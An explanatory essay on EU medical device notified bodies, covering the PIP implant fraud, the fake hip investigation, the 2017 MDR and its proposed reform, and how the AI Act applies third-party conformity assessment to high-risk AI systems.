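# EU medical device notified bodies as a model for third-party assessment of AI

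## Private certification of medical devices and the breast implant scandal, 1985 to 2012

Notified bodies are organisations, most of them private, that certify that products comply with European Union law before they go on sale. Manufacturers of pacemakers, hip implants and most other medical devices above the lowest risk class must pay a notified body for a certificate. The checking procedure is legally called conformity assessment. The EU uses the same arrangement for lifts, pressure vessels and many other goods, and its AI Act of 2024 adopts it for some high-risk AI systems. Medical devices provide three decades of evidence on how paid certifiers perform, which is relevant to proposals for outside audits of the most capable AI models.

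### Why the law leaves the detail to standards

The arrangement began as trade policy. In the early 1980s the member states of the European Community, the EU's predecessor, had different technical rules for the same goods, and the Community was slowly replacing them with one detailed directive after another. In its *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (1985), the Council of the European Communities sought to halt "the proliferation of excessively technical separate Directives for each product" and settle the rules for a wide range of goods at once. The law would state only essential requirements, meaning the safety a product must achieve. Standards organisations, chiefly the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, would write the technical detail at the European Commission's request. These documents are now called harmonised standards.

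These standards are voluntary. Authorities must presume that a product made to a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements it covers, while a manufacturer that uses its own method must prove that the method is good enough. Industry had lobbied for something like this. A British minister who attended the meeting told Parliament that the new arrangements should bring down trade barriers faster (Hansard, *HC Deb 22 May 1985 vol 79 c450W*, 1985).

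The original plan gave outside certifiers a fairly modest role. The Council did not want every directive to require third-party certification, and it expected certifiers to be used mainly where no standard existed or where a manufacturer had not followed one. It also thought the method suitable only where lawmakers could separate essential requirements from manufacturing specifications, so it gave safety rules priority over health rules. Medical devices did not fit this condition well, because the safety of an implant depends heavily on what the factory puts into it. The Community still applied the method to them, in directives on active implants such as pacemakers (1990), medical devices generally (1993) and diagnostic tests (1998). According to *EU MDD 93/42/EEC*, the free movement of goods was an original purpose of all three.

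### From designation to the CE marking

Under the 1993 directive, a national authority assessed whether an organisation was competent and independent enough to act as a certifier, designated it for particular kinds of device, and notified the Commission and the other member states, hence the name "notified body". A manufacturer then chose a notified body in any member state and signed a contract with it. Whichever body it chose, a certificate allowed it to sell the device throughout the European market.

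The notified body audited the manufacturer's quality system (its documented procedures for design, purchasing, production and inspection). For devices in class III, the highest risk class, it also examined the technical file on the product's design, according to the law firm Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies*. If the auditors were satisfied, the notified body issued a certificate, and the manufacturer affixed the CE marking to declare that the device met EU requirements. The notified body then carried out periodic surveillance audits. The directive also allowed it to make unannounced visits and test products during those visits.

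Authorities designate notified bodies, although lawyers and journalists often write that they "accredit" them. Through designation, the state gives a certifier legal power under a particular law. In accreditation, a national accreditation body attests that a laboratory or certifier meets a technical standard for organisations of its kind. An authority may treat accreditation as evidence of competence, but only a designated certifier can issue the certificate that a pacemaker needs.

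In the United States, unlike in Europe, a public agency decides whether a company may market a device, as the journalist Cohen (2012) noted in *Notified bodies* for the medical journal BMJ. The strictest route through that agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), is premarket approval, which requires evidence that a high-risk device is both safe and effective. In *European medical device regulation*, the French drug bulletin Prescrire pointed to devices that the FDA had rejected but European patients had received. Defenders of the European system replied that drug-style trials would keep useful devices from patients. A new hip, for example, might need a trial of at least ten years to show its durability, according to an estimate in Health Business. American review is not uniformly demanding either, since thousands of devices reach the US market without clinical trials, as Mesh Medical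 Device News Desk noted.

### The PIP fraud

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants run by Jean-Claude Mas, hired the German testing company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. The dates here come from *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. After the EU moved breast implants into class III, PIP submitted the design of its silicone gel implant on 25 February 2004, and TÜV Rheinland certified it nineteen days later, on 15 March.

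The file specified a gel from the supplier Nusil. Criminal investigators later established that PIP had been using another gel, made with industrial silicone, since October 2002. The design certificate therefore described a product that PIP was no longer making consistently.

PIP could hide this because it knew when the auditors were coming. Nigel Mercer, chair of an expert group at the British device regulator, told a parliamentary committee in July 2025 that Mas had the improper materials removed from the site before each inspection and replaced with the certified ones (*Written evidence from Mr Nigel Mercer*). TÜV Rheinland carried out 13 checks at PIP between October 1997 and January 2010 and never recorded a breach of the rules, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported in *Prothèses PIP*.

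PIP's staff concealed purchases of the unapproved gel by deleting them from the company's database, but they left the records of approved Nusil gel purchases intact. Nusil purchases fell sharply from 2002 and stopped completely in 2004, a year in which PIP made about 20,000 of the implants, as many as in the three years before. Anyone who compared the gel purchases with the production figures would have seen that the implants had to contain something else.

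Reports from surgeons provided much less evidence. Citing a report by the French health authorities, TÜV Rheinland told the courts that the cumulative rupture rate of PIP's gel implants had stayed near 0.04% from 2002 to 2007, about average for the industry, and had risen noticeably only at the end of 2009. On 16 and 17 March 2010 inspectors from the French health products agency, AFSSAPS, visited PIP and found the substitution. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. Because the gel could inflame tissue and the implants could rupture early, the French health ministry advised women to have them removed as a precaution.

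Estimates of how many women received PIP implants differ. Another *Prothèses PIP* article in Le Quotidien du Médecin gives the French agency's figures of 30,000 women in France and 300,000 worldwide, with more than 7,500 ruptures. FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* reports more than 400,000 women in 68 countries. By 2018, over 18,000 women in France had had their implants removed. Not every implant was defective, but Mercer points out that patients in the UK could not learn which kind they had, because PIP's records had been destroyed and Britain had no implant register. A criminal court sentenced Mas to four years in prison, and he died in 2019.

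### Who pays when a certifier misses a fraud

PIP had no money left, so the women sued its certifier. In November 2013 a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable and ordered provisional payments of €3,000 to each of 1,700 women. An appeal court reversed the ruling in 2015, and the women faced having to repay the money.

Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. She argued that a look at delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the directive required. In its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), the EU court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records. But once it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary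 to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that certification exists to protect patients, but left the conditions for compensation to national law.

That last point largely explains why outcomes differed by country. For liability, German law required the breach of a protective rule or a contractual duty. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) records that German courts dismissed the claims in more than 240 decisions, the last of which became final in 2023. Belgian, Italian and Spanish courts also rejected claims. French law makes anyone whose fault causes damage liable for it, and the French cases depended on what counts as evidence of a problem.

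In October 2018 the Cour de cassation overturned the 2015 appeal ruling. TÜV Rheinland's subcontractor had stated that it checked PIP's raw material records, and the judges reasoned that a certifier that checks such records must act on any glaring mismatch. In February 2021 the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first appeal court to hold TÜV Rheinland liable. It awarded €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). A Paris appeal court also found the company liable in May 2021, but only for the period from September 2006 to April 2010, as Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP* reported. The Aix court later granted 13 women individual awards of between €7,000 and just over €37,000, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

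TÜV Rheinland maintains in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that its role was to verify procedures, not to test finished products, and that the criminal courts had recognised it as a victim of PIP's fraud. Before the Cour de cassation, it also argued that reconciling gel with output was complex, because auditors would have had to pick out the Nusil gel from many raw materials, isolate one type of implant from the rest of production, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. It said that no one does this without a reason for suspicion.

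This argument has some force, because under the Schmitt ruling an auditor who never compares the figures may never find the evidence that triggers a duty to investigate. The French judges avoided this circularity by relying on what the auditors had already inspected. On 25 May 2023 they upheld the finding of fault, holding that a full year without gel purchases was itself a warning sign that called for an unannounced visit or at least a question to the supplier. They set aside the damages because the Aix court had held TÜV Rheinland liable for implants from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. An appeal court in Lyon now has to settle the damages.

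In its latest reported rulings, of 31 January and 5 June 2024, the Cour de cassation again accepted that the certifier could be liable for inspections it should have made (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*).

### The fake hip

While the first PIP claims were under way, the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph tested whether notified bodies would turn away a bad product from an honest-looking client. Their reporters posed as representatives of a Chinese company with a fictitious metal-on-metal hip implant called the Changi TMH. Its design copied a hip implant that its manufacturer had recalled worldwide, and the dossier stated that tests had shown potentially toxic levels of metal ions in the body. The reporters asked 14 notified bodies in five countries for quotations, as described in Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device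 regulation* (2012).

By Mesh Medical Device News Desk's count, only four of the 14 raised concerns about the implant. The reporters filed a paid application in Slovakia and received provisional approval there and later in the Czech Republic, according to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*. An official at ITC, a Czech notified body, told them it was on the side of manufacturers, not patients. EVPU, in Slovakia, offered to "cross the line" and advise on the application it would be judging, which the rules forbade. *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes a meeting in Seoul at which a partner firm of a Czech notified body came close to guaranteeing access to the European market.

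Notified bodies charged from €2,750 to €50,000, not including annual checks. They also competed on speed and on the success rates they promised, and one in Hungary said that its clients rarely if ever failed. A manufacturer could therefore find out how lenient a certifier was likely to be before hiring it. The UK Parliament's *Tighten safety on medical implants* reports that MPs on the Science and Technology Committee called this "forum shopping" and said it shocked them.

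The test is limited evidence because much of what the reporters recorded was sales talk, and provisional approval is not a certificate. The Hungarian Ministry of Human Resources' *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate* reports that officials found Hungary's notified bodies had made no offer and signed no contract, because the data on the device were insufficient. The test also involved only 14 of more than 70 notified bodies, so it cannot show how common the practice was. But a lenient minority matters more than its size suggests, because a manufacturer with a weak product can choose its certifier and needs only one that is willing. The certifiers' association responded in Team-NB's *Team NB position regarding the Telegraph article* by making its voluntary code of conduct compulsory for members, and accepted that the system needed better implementation.

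### Incentives, powers and deception

Many critics concluded that Europe needed an agency like the FDA. The trade journal Clinica disagreed in *Time to think again over EU scrutiny measure*, arguing that even approval by a public authority before sale would not have prevented PIP's fraud. This is persuasive as a claim about deception, because a reviewer at an agency would have read the same file about the same Nusil gel. American authorities did keep PIP's silicone implants from American patients by refusing them in May 2000, a decision that never reached TÜV Rheinland. But the refusal came more than two years before the date investigators gave for the change of gel, so it cannot have rested on detecting that change.

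The argument is a weaker excuse for how notified bodies used their powers. PIP's staff set up their concealment only when they heard that an audit was coming, and the Aix judges concluded that a surprise visit would necessarily have uncovered it. TÜV Rheinland had the legal right to make such a visit, but the directive did not require it to do so routinely. A private certifier has little reason to carry out voluntary checks that cost money and annoy the client, though no court found that TÜV Rheinland was lenient with PIP to keep its business.

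The fake hip's dossier included the test results showing it was toxic, so the case exposed weak incentives without any deception about the danger. A public agency would end the competition for clients, but it could still miss a fraud if it only read files. Compulsory surprise inspections would make a fraud like PIP's much harder to sustain, but manufacturers could still shop around for the most accommodating inspector. In September 2012, a month before the hip story appeared, the Commission proposed new rules that became the stricter Medical Devices Regulation of 2017.

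## The stricter 2017 regulation and the shortage of certifiers, 2013 to 2026

EU lawmakers took almost five years to turn the Commission's 2012 proposal into the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR). Meanwhile, the Commission tightened the old system with powers it already had. Implementing Regulation 920/2013, of September 2013, brought officials from the Commission and other member states into the assessments of notified bodies, which each country's authorities had previously done alone. In a recommendation issued the same day, the Commission advised notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every three years and to compare purchases of critical materials with the number of finished products, which nobody had done at PIP.

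On 25 September 2013 the European Parliament's health committee approved an extra review of high-risk devices before sale, according to Citeline's *EU Parliament Panel OKs Pre-Market Review Process Derided By Industry*. The chief executive of Eucomed, the manufacturers' trade group, called the review a "PMA in disguise", meaning American-style premarket approval, and said it would harm innovation and patients' access to new technology. The final law, adopted in April 2017, contains a milder version. Notified bodies still decide whether a device gets a certificate, but for some high-risk devices a panel of independent experts can give an opinion on the body's clinical assessment.

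### What the MDR requires of certifiers

The MDR made joint assessment a permanent part of designation. Experts from the Commission and other member states examine an applicant's documents and visit its premises together with the national authority, which still decides whether to designate the applicant. Applicants must meet the standards in Annex VII of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017).

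Annex VII forbids much of what certifiers told the undercover reporters with the fake hip in 2012. A notified body's advertising may not suggest that it is quicker, easier or less stringent than its rivals. It must sign its contract directly with the manufacturer, so a partner firm abroad cannot sell certification on its behalf. If a body refuses an application, or the manufacturer withdraws one, the body must record this in an electronic system that other notified bodies can consult. The manufacturer can still apply to another body, but that body can look up the earlier refusal or withdrawal. This check depends on a working database, and the EU introduced its device database, Eudamed, only gradually.

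Under the ban on consultancy, a notified body may tell a manufacturer what the rules require but not how its product could meet them. The Medical Device Coordination Group, the authorities' joint committee, explained the boundary in *Questions and answers* (2025). Before a manufacturer applies, a notified body may not look for gaps in the manufacturer's compliance or review a mock-up of its file. Nor may it carry out the manufacturer's internal audits. It may teach courses that are open to the public, but not on a client's premises.

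A notified body may not link the pay of its assessment staff to the results of assessments, and the Medical Device Coordination Group warns that even a general bonus can be a problem if it depends on the average result. The body also cannot rely only on signed declarations that staff have no conflicts of interest. It has to consider their past jobs, shareholdings and relatives.

Notified bodies find it hard to be both independent and competent. Assessors need experience of the technology, such as two years of designing, making, testing or using it, so the bodies usually hire from the industry they judge. New recruits must then wait three years before assessing a former employer, and may never assess a device they helped design. Bodies must also rotate assessment team members at intervals and give the final review to someone who took no part in the assessment. A body therefore needs several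 people who understand heart valves before it can properly certify one. The manufacturer still chooses and pays the body, as it did before 2017.

### A hip implant from application to surveillance

A manufacturer with a new hip implant, which is a class III device, first asks a notified body for a quotation. The body checks that the product is a medical device and that the manufacturer has classified it correctly, then explains its timetable, fees and document requirements. Each body sets its own prices under the MDR, but must publish a list of standard fees. The manufacturer submits a signed application, and the two sides agree a contract that allows the body to suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate. The body must also confirm that it has enough suitable staff for the job.

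Auditors then visit the factory and examine the quality system. If a supplier strongly influences the quality of the implant and the manufacturer cannot show that it controls that supplier, the auditors visit the supplier too. Other specialists study the technical file, which covers laboratory tests, the biological risks of long contact with the body, and shelf life. If the evidence is insufficient, the notified body must run further tests or have the manufacturer run them.

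Clinical evidence is usually the hardest part. The MDR normally requires a clinical investigation (a study in patients) for implants and other class III devices. A manufacturer can avoid one by showing that its device is equivalent to another already on the market. If that device belongs to a competitor, the manufacturer needs a contract giving it full access to the competitor's technical documentation, and few competitors have a reason to sign one.

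The notified body writes a report on this evidence and, for most new class III implants, sends it to an expert panel. The panel has 21 days to decide whether to give an opinion and 60 days to deliver it. The body may depart from the opinion but must justify doing so. A reviewer from outside the assessment team then checks the whole file for unresolved faults, and the body issues or refuses the certificate. A certificate lasts at most five years, and the body can attach conditions and set dates for reviewing new clinical data.

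In 2022, notified bodies reported that certification took 13 to 18 months on average. TÜV Rheinland took 19 days to certify the design of PIP's gel implant in 2004, but it had already approved the company's quality system years earlier.

After certification, auditors return at least once a year. At least once every five years they must visit unannounced and test samples from production, which is less often than the Commission recommended in 2013. For class III devices they must also test critical materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities bought match the number of finished devices. TÜV Rheinland argued in France that nobody makes this comparison without a reason for suspicion, a claim that would now be hard to defend.

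### How the shortage arose

The MDR required every body that had worked under the old directives to apply for a new designation, and a body could not accept MDR applications until its designation became valid. More than 70 bodies had been active in 2012. When the MDR took effect on 26 May 2021, a year late because of COVID-19, only about 20 had been designated under it. The total had risen to 51 by December 2025, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025).

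Demand for assessments grew while the supply of certifiers shrank. The MDR applied to devices already on sale, so a pacemaker model that surgeons had implanted for fifteen years needed a new certificate based on evidence that met the new standard. Each assessment also took more work, because the notified body had to examine more clinical evidence and more people had to handle the file.

Many old certificates were due to expire within a few months of each other, which made the shortage worse. The EU allowed certificates issued under the old directives to remain valid for a transitional period, and many manufacturers renewed theirs shortly before the MDR applied. In January 2023 the Commission reported that almost 23,000 old certificates were still valid in 2022 and that about 17,000 of them would expire in the first five months of 2024. By October 2022 notified bodies had received 8,120 applications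 under the MDR and issued 1,990 certificates. The Commission expected them to have issued roughly 7,000 by May 2024, less than a third of the almost 23,000 old certificates.

The shortage of certifiers explains only part of this. The 8,120 applications were far fewer than the old certificates, which suggests that many manufacturers had not yet applied. The comparison is rough, since one new certificate may replace several old ones. But the European Commission also blames manufacturers' poor preparation, along with notified bodies' limited capacity and the stricter requirements.

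The EU extended the deadlines in March 2023 because hospitals risked running out of devices. Class III devices and most class IIb implants now have until 31 December 2027, and lower-risk devices until 31 December 2028. To use the extra time, a manufacturer had to apply for certification by May 2024 and sign a contract with a notified body by September 2024, and it may not significantly change the device's design or purpose. The extension kept products in hospitals, but it let devices approved under the old, weaker system stay on sale for more than ten years after lawmakers adopted its replacement. The limit on changes also discouraged manufacturers from improving old devices.

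### The 2025 evaluation and the plan to loosen the rules

The European Commission began evaluating the device rules in 2024 and published the results with its reform proposal on 16 December 2025. The Commission found that the MDR had strengthened the supervision of notified bodies, their assessments and the clinical evidence behind devices, and that patients and health systems were beginning to benefit. But it judged the costs high and often out of proportion to the risk. Manufacturers could not predict how long certification would take, and fewer innovative and niche devices were available.

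National authorities and notified bodies also applied the same rules differently. This is serious because a manufacturer with a weak product benefits from those differences when it chooses a certifier. The Commission linked these differences to the shortage. Slow designation limits the number of certifiers, fragmented supervision lets their practices diverge, and incomplete clinical evidence lengthens each assessment.

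The evaluation provides firmer evidence about the MDR's burdens than about its effect on safety. The Commission acknowledged that gaps and inconsistencies in clinical evidence made it harder to show that the MDR was achieving its safety aims. Nobody can yet say how many injuries the stricter checks have prevented, or how many looser rules would cause.

The proposal keeps private notified bodies under national supervision but changes much of what they do:

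| | MDR | December 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates | Expire after five years at most | No fixed expiry; periodic reviews according to risk |
| Routine audits | At least once a year | Every two years where no safety problem has appeared; remote audits possible |
| Unannounced audits | At least once every five years | Only for cause |
| Technical files for class IIa and IIb devices | A sample at first, then more during surveillance | One representative device per group, category or whole portfolio; no systematic reviews during surveillance |
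| Fees | Each body sets its own | The Commission may set their level and structure; small firms pay less |
| Supervision of notified bodies | Full reassessment every five years | No full reassessment; joint teams help monitor each body at least every two years |

Notified bodies and manufacturers would also agree in advance which changes to a device need approval. Makers of well-known products could rely on a wider range of clinical data, and some devices, including certain software, would move to a lower risk class. A separate amendment would exempt medical devices from the AI Act's direct requirements.

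The hip implant would still get a full file review and fall within the scope of expert panel consultation. The larger change would come after certification. Today a certificate expires unless it is renewed, so a notified body with doubts can decline to renew it. If the certificate were open-ended, the body would have to suspend or withdraw a paying client's approval. Periodic reviews might prompt it to do so, but that decision would be more confrontational than declining to renew.

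### The case for loosening and the objections

The best argument for the reform is that delay can also hurt patients. A small company may stop making a device for a rare condition if recertification costs more than the device earns, and surgeons may have no substitute. Certifiers' time is also limited, so reviewing another file for a familiar medium-risk product leaves them less time to assess a new implant. The European Commission estimates that the measures would save more than €3 billion a year. Manufacturers broadly agree with the reform. Their trade association, MedTech Europe (2026), supports open-ended certificates and simpler control of changes, and maintains that both would preserve patient safety.

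The consultation offers less support for the proposal than its size implies, because companies and business associations sent 260 of the 427 submissions, while notified bodies sent five and consumer organisations one. The Commission decided against a formal impact assessment because it considered the changes targeted and urgent. It published an estimate of the savings but has no comparable estimate of how many unsafe devices fewer checks might let through.

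BioMed Alliance (2026), which represents medical and research societies, agrees with industry that the current rules have raised costs and reduced the supply of essential devices. But it insists that simplification must not weaken safety standards or make clinical evidence less transparent. It cites examples of devices approved by equivalence to another device, a route the proposal would make easier. Equivalence is weak evidence of safety if the comparison device is itself unsafe. The fake hip, for example, was modelled on a recalled one.

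Certifiers object most strongly to the loss of routine unannounced audits. TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, accused the Commission in *Medizinprodukte* of abandoning the precautionary principle, citing the near-abolition of these audits and a reduction in other checks. Its members, including PIP's certifier TÜV Rheinland, sell these audits, so they stand to lose income.

The objection still has merit. Under a for-cause rule, a notified body needs a reason for suspicion before it can make an unannounced visit, and a manufacturer committing fraud will try not to give it one. At PIP, surgeons' reports provided no such reason for years. Routine audits could provide one if auditors kept comparing materials with output, but those audits would also become less frequent, and some would be held by video.

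Joint monitoring would improve oversight because outside experts would review each notified body more often, which should make it harder for a national authority to tolerate a lenient one. It would not replace factory visits, because a team reviewing a certifier's files sees only what the certifier recorded about the manufacturer. Regulated fees would stop certifiers from undercutting one another on price, but they could still attract clients by being quick or undemanding. If the Commission set fees too low, some certifiers might leave the market and bring the shortage back.

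On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform. The committee largely kept the Commission's text, with some changes, according to RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists (*EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). TÜV-Verband responded the same day that the committee had missed a chance to improve patient safety and that fewer independent checks could create new risks.

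After the vote, Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a final text before the law changes. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Neufassung der EU-Medizinprodukteverordnung* (2026) reported in July that these talks could start around the end of 2026. Meanwhile, makers of older class III devices have about a year left to obtain MDR certificates.

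## How the AI Act adopted the notified body system, 2021 to 2026

In April 2021, a month before the MDR took effect, the Commission proposed to regulate AI in much the same way as pacemakers and lifts. The resulting AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets essential requirements for high-risk AI systems and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. Providers, the companies that develop these systems and sell them under their own names, must manage risks, control the quality of training data, and keep technical documentation and logs. They must also make the systems accurate, secure and open to human oversight. The systems then undergo a conformity assessment before receiving the CE marking. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules that do not involve notified bodies.

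### Who may assess an AI system

Articles 28 to 39 set the rules for notified bodies. Each member state names a notifying authority, which may not sell assessments or consultancy. An organisation applies to this authority to become a notified body, with an accreditation certificate if it has one. As under the MDR, a notified body must be independent of the companies it assesses, may not sell them consultancy, and needs enough in-house expertise to judge its subcontractors' work. The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the application relies on accreditation and two months if it relies on other evidence.

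Supervision is lighter than under the MDR because the Act has no joint assessments. The national authority notifies the Commission and the other member states only after it has decided to designate a body. The Commission can investigate a notified body whose competence it doubts, and can suspend or withdraw the designation if the member state fails to act, but the body may already have issued certificates by then.

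The Act contains safeguards against shopping around between notified bodies. A notified body must tell the others about certificates it has refused, suspended or withdrawn, and a provider must declare that it has not lodged the same application elsewhere. But unlike the MDR, the Act does not make bodies record withdrawn applications, so a provider that expects a refusal has a reason to withdraw first.

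### Checking your own system, or paying someone else to

The simpler procedure is internal control, set out in Annex VI. The provider verifies that its quality system meets the Act's requirements, checks the technical documentation against the rules, and confirms that it designed and monitors the system as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity. Nobody outside the company has to look at the system before it goes on sale, although the authorities can demand the documentation afterwards.

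Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the provider's quality system and documentation. The provider must give it full access to the training, validation and test datasets where it needs them. The body can ask for more evidence or further tests, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself. It can also obtain the trained model, including its parameters (the numerical values the model has learned), but only after it has exhausted every other reasonable means and made a reasoned request. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

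An assessor with these powers is better placed than PIP's certifier was, because it can run the trained model and does not have to trust the provider's description. But because access to the model is a last resort, a provider whose documents look complete may never have to hand it over. Annex VII also requires periodic audits but not unannounced visits. The body may test the system again during an audit, which would help it notice if the provider has replaced the certified version.

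### Three systems compared

Software that marks possible tumours on chest scans informs a diagnosis, so it generally falls into class IIa or higher under the MDR and needs a notified body. The AI Act classifies it as high-risk for that reason. The manufacturer does not need a second certificate, because its notified body adds the AI Act's requirements to the device assessment.

Annex III of the Act classifies recruitment as a high-risk use of AI, which includes tools that rank job applicants. The provider of such a tool carries out its own conformity assessment, called internal control, without a notified body, however serious the consequences for a rejected applicant. Some recruitment software is exempt from the high-risk category because it performs only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting files by format. This exemption does not cover tools that profile applicants.

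Face recognition is also in Annex III if it identifies people at a distance, for example by matching stadium camera footage against a database. Unlocking a phone with its owner's face is not covered, because it only confirms an identity. The provider may use internal control if it has applied harmonised standards in full, or common specifications, which the Commission can write as a substitute. Otherwise it must hire a notified body. If police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

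| | Diagnostic imaging software | Hiring tool | Face recognition system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why it is high-risk | The MDR requires a notified body | Annex III lists recruitment | Annex III lists remote biometric identification |
| Who assesses it | A notified body, under the MDR procedure | The provider | A notified body, unless the provider applies standards in full |
| Outside access to datasets before sale | Yes, where necessary | None required | Yes, where necessary, if a notified body is involved |
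| Longest certificate | Five years | No certificate | Four years |
| Requirements apply from | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |

### Why so few systems need an outsider

The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius predicted in 2021, from the Commission's draft, that few systems would need an outside assessor. The final law matches their prediction. Annex III covers eight areas, including education, credit, policing and border control, and internal control is the rule in seven of them. Biometrics is the exception, but even there a provider can avoid the notified body once suitable standards exist. The Act guarantees private assessors lasting work only on products such as medical devices, which they were already assessing.

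Lawmakers limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase", arguing that certifiers had experience of product safety but little of the risks posed by stand-alone AI systems, such as discrimination. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, but it must first consider whether notified bodies have enough capacity. This requirement is sensible, given what happened to medical devices after 2021, but it creates a circular problem, since companies have little reason to train assessors for work that the law does not require.

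Scholars have also criticised the use of private assessors hired by the providers they assess. The Act addresses this mostly through independence rules, which forbid consultancy and financial ties but still let the provider choose and pay its assessor, the weakness that the fake hip exposed.

An amendment of July 2026 removes the choice in a few cases. Under the new Article 75, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), some providers must apply to the Commission for an outside assessment. The Commission assigns the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf but is still paid directly by the provider. The Commission can withdraw the task immediately if the body performs badly. The rule covers AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems within very large online platforms and search engines.

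This improves on the device model, because a notified body that wants more of this work has to satisfy the Commission and gains nothing from a reputation for leniency. But in practice it will apply to very few systems, mainly biometric ones. The rule for companies that build on their own models excludes medical devices and other regulated products, and most other high-risk systems do not need an outside assessor.

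### Systems that change after certification

Unlike a hip implant, an AI system may change after it leaves the provider, who may retrain it every month. The Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Annex VII, the provider must tell the notified body about a relevant change before making it. The body then decides whether the change requires a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

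Some systems continue to learn while in use. Their providers can describe the expected changes, and the resulting performance, in the technical documentation at the first assessment. Changes within that plan do not count as substantial modifications. For example, the maker of the tumour software could specify that it will learn from each hospital's scans, which tests it must pass after each update, and how much its error rates may change. An update within those limits would need no new assessment, but one that extended the software to children might.

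The notified body is then approving future systems it has not seen. The quality of its decision depends on whether the planned tests would catch a harmful update, so it has to examine the tests as carefully as the current model. With a hiring tool, the provider itself writes the plan, approves it, and later decides whether an update falls outside it. A company under pressure to release an improvement has a clear incentive to interpret its own plan loosely.

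### The 2026 amendment

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. By late 2025 neither the standards nor the assessors were ready, and the Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus. The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

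Systems on the market before those dates come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if unchanged, but a private employer could keep using an unchanged hiring tool indefinitely. Older medical devices, by contrast, must eventually obtain an MDR certificate. The AI rule gives providers a reason to launch before the high-risk rules apply and then avoid improvements that would bring the system under them.

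The amendment also rewrote Article 43(3), which governs AI in products. The adopted text still lets notified bodies test datasets for such systems, although BSI, a British standards organisation with a notified body in the Netherlands, had said in April 2026 that the draft would stop them from doing so. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy, the article applies points 4.3, 4.4 and 4.5 of Annex VII, which provide for access to datasets, further tests and, as a last resort, access to the trained model. It also adds the Annex VII rules on assessing the provider's quality system and on surveillance, which the 2024 version had left out, so on paper assessors of AI in medical devices have more to check than before.

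Article 43(3) is less clear about when manufacturers may certify their own products. Some product laws allow this if the manufacturer follows harmonised standards. Under the amended article, a manufacturer can use this option for a product with high-risk AI only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all of the Act's requirements for the system. But the article also states that a high-risk safety component does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to choose an outside assessment. Before any AI standards exist, the article could therefore be read as either allowing a company to certify its own product or requiring an outside assessment. Makers of diagnostic software do not face this problem, because the MDR gives them no such option.

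### Standards and assessors

The amendment's preamble attributes the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national systems for conformity assessment. These problems affect the three example systems differently. The provider of a hiring tool can still assess itself, but with less guidance on what counts as good enough. The notified body for the tumour software also has less guidance, and different bodies may reach different conclusions. A face recognition company with neither standards nor common specifications to follow must hire a notified body, so late standards increase demand for assessors when the fewest are available.

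Authorities also designate each notified body for specific types of AI system, using a list of codes in the new Annex XIV, and the body may assess only those types. One group of codes corresponds to the product laws, so a body with the code for lifts could not use it to assess a diagnostic program. This should keep unqualified assessors out. It also means that one field could have too few notified bodies even if the total number looks adequate.

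Team-NB, the certifiers' association, warned of a bottleneck in May 2026. To prevent one, the amended law lets existing notified bodies for medical devices and other products assess AI before they obtain a separate designation under the AI Act. Their current designation must already have covered the Act's main conditions on independence, integrity and competence. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for the new designation. Where the product law provides for it, they can use a single application and a unified assessment, and their existing documents can speed up the process.

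This transition is better than the one to the MDR, but the timetable is still tight because authorities will have about six months between the last applications and the start of the rules for products. Notified bodies also need expertise that designation does not give them. To assess the tumour software, they need people who understand both chest scans and machine learning and who are independent of the companies whose products they judge.

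### Should medical devices leave the AI Act?

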